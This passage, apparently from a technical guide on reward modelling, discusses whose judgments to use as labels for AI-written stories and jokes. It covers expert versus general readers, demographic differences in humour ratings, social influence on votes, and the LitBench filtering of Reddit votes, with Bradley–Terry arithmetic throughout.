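Trained readers agreed with each other far more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted text, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two assessors, was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. For fine-tuned text it was 0.67 and 0.12. The low agreement among general readers doesn't by itself show that they were guessing or that a developer should discard their labels.

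If all of them had clicked at random, though, the AI excerpts would have won about half the time. The excerpts won 57% of some 2,850 judgments, far more than chance would produce.

A group of readers can have a clear average preference and almost no agreement. Suppose every general reader has a 57% chance of choosing the AI excerpt, whatever the pair. The AI excerpts will win overall, but kappa will be 0, because knowing one reader's choice on a given pair doesn't help predict another's. Kappa measures whether readers agree about the particular pairs in which one kind of text does better or worse, not which kind they prefer on average.

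Chakrabarty and colleagues call the general readers' choices "a distinct preference pattern rather than mere noise". That seems right for the group, but it doesn't show that each reader had a considered preference. If 70% of them had clicked at random and the other 30% had chosen AI three times out of four, the group would still have chosen AI close to 57% of the time. To screen for inattention, the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations, and they flagged explanations that were generic or contradicted the choice. But 30 seconds is little time to read up to 900 words. To distinguish varied tastes from inattention, they would have needed the same people to judge some pairs twice.

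Other evidence suggests that the groups differ in taste as well as in care. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) used five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. When they compared which features each model relied on, the readers fell into two clusters. Choices in the first, mainly non-experts, depended more on readability and richness of language, while choices in the second, mainly experts, depended more on the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

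No dataset contained ratings from both groups, which weakens this evidence. Critics rated some collections, while business students or online workers rated others, so apparent differences between readers could come from differences between the stories or the rating forms. The importance scores also have no direction, so they can show that sentence length mattered to a reader but not whether that reader liked long sentences.

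Marco and colleagues also list six earlier comparisons of human and AI writing. Average readers favored the AI writing in both studies that used them as judges, while literary experts favored the human writing in both of theirs. The human writers also varied across the comparisons, from amateurs to established authors, so the experiment that gave both groups of judges the same excerpts is more convincing.

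For a developer, low agreement is partly a matter of numbers. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two readers' choices, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average verdicts of two separate panels, each with *n* readers, would correlate:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

Three trained readers with a kappa of 0.41 give a panel reliability of about 0.68, and 19 general readers with a kappa of 0.08 give about 0.62. The large panel is therefore almost as repeatable as the small one, but not necessarily cheaper. Three trained readers cost $22.50 per pair at the study's rate for quality judgments. At about $15 an hour, 19 general readers would cost nearly $24 per pair if each spent five minutes on it. Adding more general readers also wouldn't bring the verdict closer to that of the trained readers.

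### Reward models built on expert judgment

Expert labels are scarce, so developers have looked for ways to learn more from each expert. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, drew their training data from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a version that a trained writer had improved. In one pair, the editor deleted a comparison between the rhythm of the rain and the narrator's heartbeat. The edited version counts as preferred, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. Because the two versions share most of their content, the preference can be traced fairly directly to the editor's changes.

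The researchers tested the resulting reward model on five sets of pairs. The table compares it with o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that had no special training for the task.

| Pairs | Source of the label | Reward model trained on edits | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from one plot, by a *New Yorker* author or by AI | Three experts | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Three professional writers | 72.6% | 41.4% |
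| Famous author against a student's imitation | Assumed | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Famous author against an AI version | Assumed | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| AI answers to creative prompts on LM Arena | Public votes | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The reward model's average of 74.3% is the highest of any system in the test, but it includes pairs that nobody compared. In the rows marked "assumed", the researchers took the famous author's paragraph to be the better one. That is often a reasonable guess, but a model can score well on such pairs by recognizing AI text, and Pangram scored 100% on the famous authors against AI. Later in the paper, the researchers added paragraphs by prizewinning authors to the training data with a score of 10 and published work by MFA students with a score of 7.5. They based these scores on reputation and publication, without having a reader judge each paragraph.

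The other problem is in the last row, where the model trained on expert edits did no better than chance at predicting votes by the public at LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu suggest that these votes may be broader and noisier, but noise can't be the whole explanation, since o3 predicted almost 60% of them. The Arena texts also differ in length and type from the training paragraphs, although the reward model did well on the much longer *New Yorker* stories. Most likely, the model learned a taste that the voters only partly share.

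The reward model did better with trained readers. Nine professional writers, recruited through MFA mailing lists, ranked three versions of a text: an AI draft, a randomly chosen AI edit, and the edit the reward model scored highest among 20 candidates. The highest-scored edit had the best average rank, at 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the model's ordering 66% of the time overall and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. A developer could use this pattern to decide which score differences are too small to trust.

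Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used screenwriters instead in *Rewarding Creativity*. At the Chinese company Alibaba, they collected a screenwriter's preference for each of over 4,000 pairs of story continuations and trained a generative reward model that explains its reasoning before choosing the better one. On 500 further pairs, their best model agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. With 500 pairs, 54.1% is hard to tell from guessing. Whether 68.3% is good depends on how often two screenwriters would agree with each other, because their disagreements limit how well any model can score.

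Gemini 2.5 Pro also affected which of the screenwriters' labels this reward model learned from first. The labels came without reasons, so the researchers had Gemini write the reasoning. For the first stage of training, they kept only the pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter regardless of which story came first, about 1,400 of the 4,000. The second stage added the remaining pairs, along with machine-labeled pairs on which several language models agreed. Developers who pay for expert labels to capture what language models miss should be wary of this procedure.

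Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train a story-writing policy. In comparisons with Gemini, human evaluators preferred the policy's stories 59.1% of the time and Gemini's 25.4% of the time, with the rest tied. This suggests that a moderately accurate reward model can still improve stories. The researchers acknowledge that their reward model reflects the particular people who labeled its data.

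### Which group should set the standard?

For a product that sells stories to the public, general readers are the natural judges to start with. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the general readers in their study resemble book buyers more closely than trained writers do. But those readers were all college graduates who take part in paid studies, and they read short excerpts they hadn't chosen. People who read fantasy every night may want something quite different.

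Trained readers are the better standard if the stories have to satisfy editors or help writers improve. They may also be the better standard for stories meant for the public. A general reader who judges one pair may find a stock phrase pleasant, but a policy can put the same phrase in millions of stories, and someone who has read a great deal may notice the problem early. This is plausible, but the single-pair judgments in these studies can't settle it. A developer could test it by giving general readers dozens of stories from the same policy and checking whether their choices move toward those of trained readers.

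High agreement among the trained readers is a weaker argument for choosing them. They had similar schooling, and one told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that the degree steers students toward a "very specific and sort of odd" way of writing. They had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging their peers' work. Loyalty to that style may have affected how strongly they rejected the prompted text, though it did not stop them from preferring the fine-tuned AI.

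The 28 writers were also all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, a restriction the researchers attribute to tax and payment rules. An older critic, or an editor in Lagos or Seoul, might reject different excerpts. A reward model trained on these writers' judgments would reflect the tastes of a narrow group of young writers in the United States, even if its developer described the labels simply as "expert".

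A developer who can't decide between the two groups can ask a few hundred of the intended readers to judge a sample of story pairs, then check which group's judgments better predict those readers' choices. If the trained writers' judgments do, their labels may be worth the price even for a product meant for a general audience. If neither group does much better than chance, the developer will have to collect the training labels from the intended readers.

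## Choosing whose sense of humour to learn from

Age, gender, country and personality all affect what people find funny, and a developer has to decide which of them to recruit for. Most of the effects are small on average, but two groups can differ enough on particular jokes to make opposite choices.

### Age and gender

For HaHackathon, a 2021 competition to build programs that detect humour and offence, the organisers collected 202,369 ratings of 10,000 short texts, about 20 per text. The 1,821 assessors were US citizens and native English speakers in four age groups: 18–25, 26–40, 41–55 and 56–70. About 2,000 texts came from a collection of short jokes, and the organisers chose half of those because they made fun of groups that are often abused online. The other texts came from Twitter accounts, only some of which were humorous.

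Assessors first said whether a text was meant to be funny, regardless of whether it amused them. If they said yes, they rated its humour from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". For general offence, they then said whether the text targeted people for belonging to a group or would offend many people. For personal offence, they said whether they felt hurt by it, either personally or on someone else's behalf. Anyone who answered yes rated the offence from 1 to 5.

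In *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) compared the answers by gender and age. Men and women were equally good at recognising a joke. When the researchers paired men's average humour ratings with women's, the men's rating was higher in 53.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

A gap like that might not affect a reward model. If women rated every joke a tenth of a point lower than men, both groups would still rank the jokes in the same order, and either group's choices would produce the same reward model. The gap becomes a problem when it varies from joke to joke.

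In one of the jokes, the speaker claims to help blind kids and then explains that "blind" was the verb. Women rated its general offensiveness at 2.2 on average and men at 0.17. Men rated its humour at 2.0, at least half a point higher than women did. The pattern reversed for a pun about a gay bar, which women rated at 2.6 for humour and men at 1.6, and which men found more offensive than women did. So women found the pun funnier, and men found the joke about blind kids funnier. If a developer averaged the humour ratings to choose between them, the joke about blind kids would come out ahead only if men made up about three-quarters or more of the panel.

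Meaney and colleagues took these examples from the texts where men's and women's offence ratings differed most, so the examples are not typical. Only about nine men and eleven women rated each text. If individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of 1.2, the averages of two groups that size will differ by at least one point about 6% of the time by chance. That would be more than 400 of the 6,918 texts in the main analysis. Some of the largest gaps would probably shrink if more people rated the same texts.

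Across all assessors, more offensive jokes got slightly lower humour ratings, with a correlation of −0.13 for general offence and −0.19 for personal offence. Both kinds of offence went with lower humour ratings among women, but among men only personal offence did, and general offence had almost no relationship with humour. The link grew stronger with age, and older assessors also gave higher offence ratings. A reward model trained mainly on young men's judgments might therefore put little or no penalty on jokes that insult other people.

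Use of the "I don't get it" response also varied by gender and age. On the collected jokes, women chose it in 7.4% of their ratings and men in 5.8%. Across the whole dataset, the oldest group chose it most often and the 26–40 group, which also gave the highest humour ratings, chose it least often. Meaney and colleagues cite earlier research in which women tended to say outright that they hadn't understood a joke, while men asked questions that hinted at it, so women in this study may simply have been more candid.

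If a developer leaves out answers from raters who didn't understand a joke, only those who understood it determine its average, so an obscure joke can score very well. Counting those answers as the lowest rating treats a 60-year-old's unfamiliarity with a meme as dislike. It is safer to store them separately and decide how to count them according to the audience.

### Personality and attitudes

The psychologist Willibald Ruch classifies jokes partly by their structure. In incongruity-resolution humour, the punch line makes sense of something odd ("I used to be a banker, but I lost interest"). In nonsense humour, the punch line leaves most or all of the oddity unexplained ("What's the difference between a duck? One of its legs is both the same"). Jokes of either structure can also have sexual content, which Ruch treats as a separate category.

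Conservative people tend to find resolved jokes funnier and nonsense more unpleasant. Experience seeking, a desire for novelty through art, travel or an unconventional life, has the opposite association. *Conservatism as a predictor of responses to humour-I* (Ruch and Hehl, 1986) compared four questionnaires to see which best predicted responses to resolved jokes.

Ruch measured the size of this effect in 448 people in 1988. Experience seeking correlated at −0.24 with how funny people found resolved jokes and at 0.24 with how funny they found nonsense. Its correlation with the difference between the two ratings (nonsense minus resolved jokes) was 0.40. At that correlation, about 63% of people with above-average experience seeking also have an above-average preference for nonsense, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

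Subtraction helps because it removes the effects of a person's general liking for jokes and of a good mood. Choosing between two jokes does much the same. If Ruth enjoys almost every joke, she gives both the banker joke and the duck joke higher ratings, but this doesn't affect which one she picks. Personality may therefore influence the labels used to train a reward model more than studies of single ratings suggest, at least when the two jokes have different structures.

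Correlations with the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) are generally smaller, often below 0.2. People high in openness tend to prefer nonsense, and conscientious people tend to prefer resolved jokes. Among 4,292 Germans aged 14 to 66, older people found resolved jokes funnier and nonsense less funny, and these differences closely followed age differences in conservatism.

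Personality is much more strongly linked to how people describe their own humour than to which jokes they enjoy. *Broadening Humor* reports a correlation of −0.41 between agreeableness and self-reported sarcasm. The jokes people make don't reliably predict the jokes they enjoy, and questionnaire scores for "sense of humour" can be almost unrelated to ratings of actual jokes, so a developer shouldn't use such a questionnaire to select assessors.

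*Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* (Rosenbusch and Visser, 2023) reports two studies of how well all these traits predict whether someone will like a joke. Nearly 11,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States each judged ten jokes. In the first study, people called 57% of the jokes good, so always guessing "good" would have been right 57% of the time. A model that used age, gender, personality, mood and attitudes was right 64% of the time. A model that used only other people's ratings of the joke and the same person's ratings of other jokes reached 69%. Combining all the information gave 70.5%, so traits added very little once the ratings were available.

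In the second study, people also said whether they understood each joke and whether it seemed friendly or aggressive. With these answers and the traits, the model reached 74%, compared with 67% from past ratings alone. How a person perceives a joke thus seems more informative than their personality. Some of the gain may be circular, though, because people who enjoy a joke are probably more inclined to call it friendly.

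Not all of this accuracy would carry over to a reward model. If Tomas calls nearly every joke good, his average rating helps predict his verdict on the next joke but not which of two jokes he will prefer. The developer needs to know which jokes he prefers to others, and his previous choices show this more directly than a personality test does.

### Different countries

Some personality traits predict similar joke preferences in more than one country. In *Humor appreciation and sensation seeking*, Carretero-Dios and Ruch studied 434 people in Spain and Germany, using more than one set of jokes and more than one measure of sensation seeking. In both countries, people who sought new experiences liked nonsense more, and liked jokes with a resolved incongruity less. This doesn't mean that Spaniards and Germans laugh at the same jokes.

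Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2020), in *Judge me by my size (noun), do you?*, collected ratings in India and the United States. Players filled in missing words to make stories funny, without using slang or sexual references. The researchers had already replaced four of their 50 stories because they suited only Americans, with subjects such as baseball and the Boston Tea Party. Three players from each country completed every story, and five judges from the players' country rated each version.

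The Indian judges, by majority vote, found 76% of the completed sentences funny and the US judges 85%, but the two groups were judging different people's words. The researchers suspected that the American players wrote better completions because they already knew Mad Libs, the party game the task was based on. Judges from both countries rated the same text only on the ten test stories. Neither country had anything like a single sense of humour, as agreement within each was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.21 for India and 0.17 for the United States.

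How the judges were selected may also have affected the comparison. Candidates had to rate at least three of four stories as at least slightly funny, give unaltered Wikipedia stories a zero, answer questions about the text correctly and spend at least four minutes on the task. Of 60 US candidates, 50 passed, compared with 43 of 100 Indian candidates. Some of those who failed were probably careless, but requiring candidates to find the stories funny could also exclude attentive people who disliked this kind of joke. That would make the remaining judges less representative of their country, especially in India, where more candidates failed.

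Other comparisons cover attitudes to humour rather than jokes. In *Is an Ideal Sense of Humor Gendered?*, people in the United States, Iran and Turkey described a good sense of humour, and their country predicted their answers better than their gender did. Creativity came first in all three countries, followed by hostility and sarcasm among Americans and a connection with real life among Iranians. *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?* reports that Canadian students considered humour more important than Chinese students did. These findings are a reason to sample each country separately, but a developer can't use them to predict which jokes people in each country will prefer.

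### Three audiences for one caption

Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. The editors choose three finalists from thousands of entries. For many contests, the public has also rated the entries online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) assembled about 250 of these rated contests for *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*. The contests averaged 445,000 ratings each, or roughly 73 per caption.

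Three people, two of whom had written the paper, then chose between an ordinary caption and one that either the public had rated highly or the editors had picked as a finalist. They chose the public's favourite 83.7% of the time but the editors' finalist only 64.6% of the time. The editors' choices may reflect a different taste, but they may also be less consistent, because far fewer editors than online raters take part. A language model that saw the captions but not the cartoon matched the editors 64.5% of the time, about as often as the people who could see it, so some of what distinguishes the editors' picks must be in the wording alone.

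Professional humorists are a third audience. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, asked five well-known cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts to pick the funnier caption in each of 100 pairs. One was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest. The public had ranked the two captions 1st and 1,000th in half the pairs, and 30th and 300th in the other half. The table shows how often each judge picked the caption the public had ranked higher.

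| Judge | Ranks far apart | Ranks closer |
|---|---|---|
| Humorists, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Humorists, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best humorist | 85.3% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on public rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |

On the closer pairs, two humorists agreed with each other 67.7% of the time and with the public 61.6% of the time. If they were just imprecise judges of the public's taste, they should have agreed with each other no more often than with the public. They probably shared some preferences that differed from the public's, but 50 pairs are too few to be certain.

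Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, labeled according to the public rankings. They also gave it another model's explanations of the jokes. They had first tried asking it to imagine being a particular kind of reader, such as a lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York with the magazine. The best of these descriptions raised accuracy only from 73.5% to 76.5% in a small test. For a developer who can't recruit the intended audience, a description of it is unlikely to be an adequate substitute.

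The researchers describe the tuned model as having reached the level of human experts, but the task was to predict the public's ranking, which the model had been trained to do. The humorists had instead picked the caption they themselves found funnier, so their choice counted as an error whenever it differed from the public's. A fair test of whether the model had learned the professionals' sense of humour would use their choices as the standard.

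### Predicting one player's pick

A single person's choice is harder to predict than a public ranking, which averages many people's tastes. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest card they can find, often a crude one. An online version shows one player a sentence and ten possible cards. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave 4,947 of these rounds to five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

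The models picked the same card as the player in 13% to 18% of rounds, while random guessing would get 10%. Ignoring the sentence and always choosing the card that won most often in other rounds would get 19.1%. A predictor trained on 84,110 rounds of human choices, using the text of the sentence and the cards, got only 19.8%.

These figures look worse than they are, because the player has ten options. In the version of the Bradley–Terry model for longer lists, the chance of picking card *i* is

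$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{r_j}}$$

Suppose nine cards have a score of 0 and one has a score of 0.75. The best card would win about 19% of rounds, but in a choice between two cards it would beat any of the others 68% of the time. Even someone who knew these scores exactly could predict the winner at most about 19% of the time. The real limit on accuracy is unknown, because only one player judged each round, so the researchers could not measure agreement between players.

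The models agreed with one another in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. Four of the five favoured bodily humour, choosing it in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. All five chose cards about politics or identity less often than people did, which Fettach and colleagues think may result from safety training. The models also tended to favour certain positions in the list. A developer who uses several language models as assessors may therefore mistake their shared habits for a human consensus.

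The researchers found no clear difference in how well the models matched the choices of different demographic groups, but they could identify only 824 players, too few to detect small differences. Even equal accuracy wouldn't show that two groups had the same taste, because a model can match both equally badly while they pick different cards.

### Whom to recruit, and how many

A developer should first divide the intended audience by country and language, because people can't judge a joke if they don't know what it refers to. Within a country, age and gender are worth balancing, particularly if some jokes make fun of people. Selecting assessors by personality is harder to justify, except when a product offers a lot of nonsense humour. Assessors who like tidy punch lines could then give misleading labels even if their ages and genders matched the audience.

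The same mix of assessors should rate every joke. Otherwise, a joke could score higher just because a more generous group rated it. If the panel doesn't match the audience, the developer can give more weight to underrepresented groups, provided each has enough assessors. Developers can rarely do this with existing votes. For example, Reddit votes, which some developers have used to train joke scorers, don't come with the voters' ages or countries.

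For each judgment, the developer should record an anonymous identifier for the assessor, whether they understood the joke and, separately from the humour rating, any offence they took. Age group, gender, country and first language need recording only once per person, as does a short measure of experience seeking if nonsense humour is important to the product. The company people are in and their status can also change what they find funny, so the developer should record whether the assessor was alone. Having everyone judge the same 20 or 30 jokes also helps, because the developer can see their tastes directly and compare people who otherwise saw different material.

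The number of ratings depends on the size of the gap that matters. With *n* people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of *s* for individual ratings, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about

$$1.96 \times s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With *s* = 1.2 on a five-point scale, ten people per group give a margin of about 1.05 points, so only a very large gap on a single joke would stand out. About 45 people per group would reduce the margin to half a point. Dividing the audience into four age groups and two genders would then require 360 ratings per joke, but HaHackathon collected only 20. This is why Meaney and colleagues didn't test combinations of age and gender.

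Few developers can afford that for every joke, and they don't need to. With ten ratings per group on each of 100 jokes about, say, old age, a developer could estimate the average gap for that type of joke to within roughly a tenth of a point. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because the gap varies from joke to joke and the same people rate many of them. A pilot like this can show which types of joke divide the audience, and the developer can then collect 45 or more ratings per group on a sample of jokes of those types.

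## Controlling the social conditions in which people judge

Assessors who match the intended readers can still give misleading labels if the setting affects their choices. Suppose Ruth, judging alone, slightly prefers a quiet story about a piano to one about letters. Her taste hasn't changed the next day, but she sees the same two stories on a website, where the letters story has 400 likes and the piano story has 12, and she picks the letters story.

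The Bradley–Terry model can represent such an influence with one extra term:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y) + \delta\big)$$

Here δ is the advantage that the setting gives *x*, for instance through more likes. If the two stories have equal scores and δ is 0.4, *x* wins 60% of the choices. A developer who leaves out δ will fit those choices with a score difference of 0.4, so the reward model will count the effect of the likes as quality. More data from the same website won't correct this, because the same story always has more likes. To separate quality from the effect of the likes, somebody has to change the setting while keeping the text the same.

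### Eight markets for the same songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers, could play 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

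The researchers randomly divided the people who saw these counts into eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. The same songs could therefore become popular or fail independently in each world, among similar people. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the group without counts. In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

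Visible counts made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports values of 0.28 to 0.42 for the worlds in the first run and 0.45 to 0.56 for those in the second, compared with 0.19 for the second run's group without counts.

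Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. To measure this, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another would differ by 4 percentage points. The average difference was larger between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Sorting the songs by popularity increased the average difference between worlds by about 50%, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance. The songs that did best without counts never did very badly in any world, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

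Much of the effect seems to have come from what people chose to play. In the sorted list, participants had almost a 50% chance of playing the top song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. When the order was random, the figures were about 20% and 7%. Once people had played a song, the counts made less difference. In the second run, people who could see the counts downloaded 40.1% of the songs they played and rated them 3.31 stars on average, compared with 37.7% and 3.22 stars for people who couldn't. These small gaps may partly reflect which songs each group played.

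This is a reason for developers to assign stories to assessors instead of letting them browse. If Ruth has to read both piano stories, their popularity can't affect which one she opens. A vote total depends on both how many people opened a story and what share of them liked it.

Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the second run's eight worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the new experiment's two worlds. Songs' average ranks across worlds correlated at 0.93 between the first two runs, which had similar participants, and at 0.52 between the second run and the new one. Averaging across eight worlds cancelled out much of the luck, but the new experiment had only two, so some of the drop to 0.52 may be due to luck. A developer who collects votes from a real website has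 one world and can't do this averaging.

### The effect of a single vote

Votes can also influence how people judge a text they are already looking at. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) randomly gave some comments on a news website an extra positive or negative vote. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An extra positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After an extra negative vote, other users tended to correct the rating.

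*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports different results on Reddit. One random upvote raised the average score of posts but had no significant effect on comments, while one random downvote lowered the average score of both. A downvote also made a comment less likely to reach a high score. The comment results are the relevant ones for r/WritingPrompts, where writers publish their stories as comments under a prompt. These results suggest that an early downvote distorts a story's score more than an early upvote does, though the upvote's effect may have been too small to detect.

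*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only about 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. The estimate doesn't come directly from the experiment's data, but even a much higher figure would mean that vote totals leave out most readers' opinions.

### Turning forum votes into labels

Despite these problems, votes appeal to developers because they are plentiful. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/WritingPrompts to train and test reward models for stories. It paired stories written for the same prompt and labeled the one with more upvotes as preferred. The training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023, and the test set has 2,480 later pairs.

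The researchers first removed stories with fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They then applied four filters to make the votes more informative.

| Filter | Problem it reduces | Problem that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Both stories have at least 10 upvotes | A few voters decide the label | Voters may differ from other readers |
| The vote counts differ by at least 25% | Near ties count as preferences | Small totals can differ by chance |
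| The winner appeared later | Older stories have had longer to collect votes | Early votes can influence later ones |
| Longer and shorter stories win equally often | The model learns to reward length | Other surface features can attract votes |

LitBench's vote filters are fairly lenient. The smallest winning total is 14, against a loser with 10. If two stories were equally popular and 24 people each voted independently for one of them, the split would be at least as uneven as 14 to 10 about 54% of the time. With 240 voters, a split at least as uneven as 140 to 100 would occur only about 1% of the time. Many losing stories in LitBench have close to 10 votes, so a developer with enough data could reasonably set a higher minimum.

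The timing filter keeps only wins that extra time can't explain. Suppose the quiet story appeared at nine in the morning and the letters story at noon. If the quiet story has 60 votes and the letters story 40, the three-hour head start may be the reason, so the researchers discard the pair. If the totals are reversed, the letters story won despite starting later, so they keep the pair. The filter also discards every pair in which the earlier story won because readers preferred it.

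Before the last filter, the longer story won in 65% of pairs. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often, so length alone predicted the winner no better than chance. But like the stricter test that Spangher and colleagues ran, the filter may remove some quality along with the effect of length.

### How well the filtered votes train a reward model

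The best reward model, a Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the held-out votes on 78% of pairs. A generative reward model did about equally well. Of the ten language models that Fein and colleagues tested without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%. It dates from early 2025, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

The researchers also trained a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model on less filtered data. Without the timing filter, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With that filter but without length balancing, it reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both training sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, gave worse results than the much smaller filtered set. But the drop from 78% overstates the effect of the filters, because the 78% came from the larger model.

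The test also favours filtered training data, because the test pairs went through the same filters. A model that had learned to prefer long stories was bound to lose accuracy on them. The experiment shows that filtering the training votes helps a model predict filtered votes. Testing whether it also brings the reward closer to what people enjoy when they read alone would require new judgments from readers.

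### Forty-six readers and no votes

Fein and colleagues collected human judgments of pairs of stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. The researchers recruited 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. The workers chose the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4% of the time.

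Fein and colleagues (2025) give slightly different figures in an earlier version of the paper, with 57% of choices for the favourite and 41% for the other story. They also report that the best untrained language model did no better than chance in this test.

With roughly 400 to 520 judgments, the margin of error on 56.4% is between 4 and 5 percentage points, so the result is probably not due to chance. The true margin is wider, because the same people judged several pairs and there were only 40 prompts. The preference is also weak for a comparison of the best and worst of 64 stories. A Bradley–Terry model would fit it with a score difference of about 0.26.

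The 56.4% and 78% figures are not directly comparable, because one person's choice is less predictable than a vote total. If every reader had a 56.4% chance of choosing the favourite in every pair, a majority of 11 readers would choose it about 67% of the time, which is still well below 78%. The experiment changed the readers, showed no votes and used AI-written stories all at once, so any of these changes could explain the remaining gap.

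The reward model also did poorly on most of the five sets of pairs that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had used to test their model trained on expert edits. It picked the famous author's text over a student's imitation 67% of the time, but its accuracy on the other sets was between 47% and 54%. Most of those texts were AI-written, unlike its training data, which may explain part of the failure.

### What the filters leave in

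Filtering by vote count cannot remove a taste that most voters share. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. In one 50-word winner, a woman sings to thunderous applause, bows and then starts to wash her hair. Losing stories often seemed dry or confusing, but they did not typically contain grammatical errors. A reward model trained on these votes would probably score Ruth's hidden letters above the quiet ending, which may be the wrong choice for a literary magazine's subscribers.

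The researchers also built a simple model from 32 automatically discovered features of the stories, which correctly predicted 61.2% of held-out pairs. Stories scored higher for detailed inner thoughts, references to the story itself and witty or dark dialogue, and lower for sustained first-person narration and long explanations of an invented world. Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes reflect literary quality. Some of these features could equally be the customs of one forum, and we can't tell which from agreement with that forum's votes. Reddit's users are also more often male and educated than the general public, according to sources that the earlier version cites.

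The timing filter also leaves the effects of early votes in place. A story that appeared later and won may still have done so because its first voter upvoted it or because its rival received an early downvote. A developer who runs the website could reduce these effects by hiding all scores for the first day. For old votes, the better option is to have independent readers judge a sample of the pairs and measure how often they prefer the losing story.

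### Names and labels

Reddit shows who wrote each story, and Fein and colleagues list an author's reputation among the influences on votes that they couldn't exclude. If a writer's followers upvote everything she posts, a reward model trained on those votes may learn to reward her habits, including ones her followers merely tolerate.

Labeling a text as written by a person or an AI could have a similar effect. The label's effect cancels out when both stories in a pair come from the same policy and have the same label, unless the label changes what assessors look for. It doesn't cancel out when a dataset pairs human stories with AI ones. If assessors mark down anything labeled as AI, the reward model will learn to penalize whatever distinguishes the text of the AI stories, such as certain stock phrases. A policy trained on that reward would avoid those phrases even if readers who didn't know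 the source would enjoy them.

A developer can measure the effect by showing the same pair with different labels. Let one random group of assessors see the correct labels and another see them swapped. Say the human story wins 65% of choices when its label is correct and 45% when it is labeled as AI. The corresponding differences on the Bradley–Terry scale are 0.62 and −0.20. If *d* is the advantage of the text and δ the advantage of the "human" label, then

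$$d + \delta = 0.62 \qquad d - \delta = -0.20$$

which gives *d* = 0.21 and δ = 0.41. In this invented case, the label matters about twice as much as the text. Because the swapped labels deceive people, the developer should tell participants about them afterwards.

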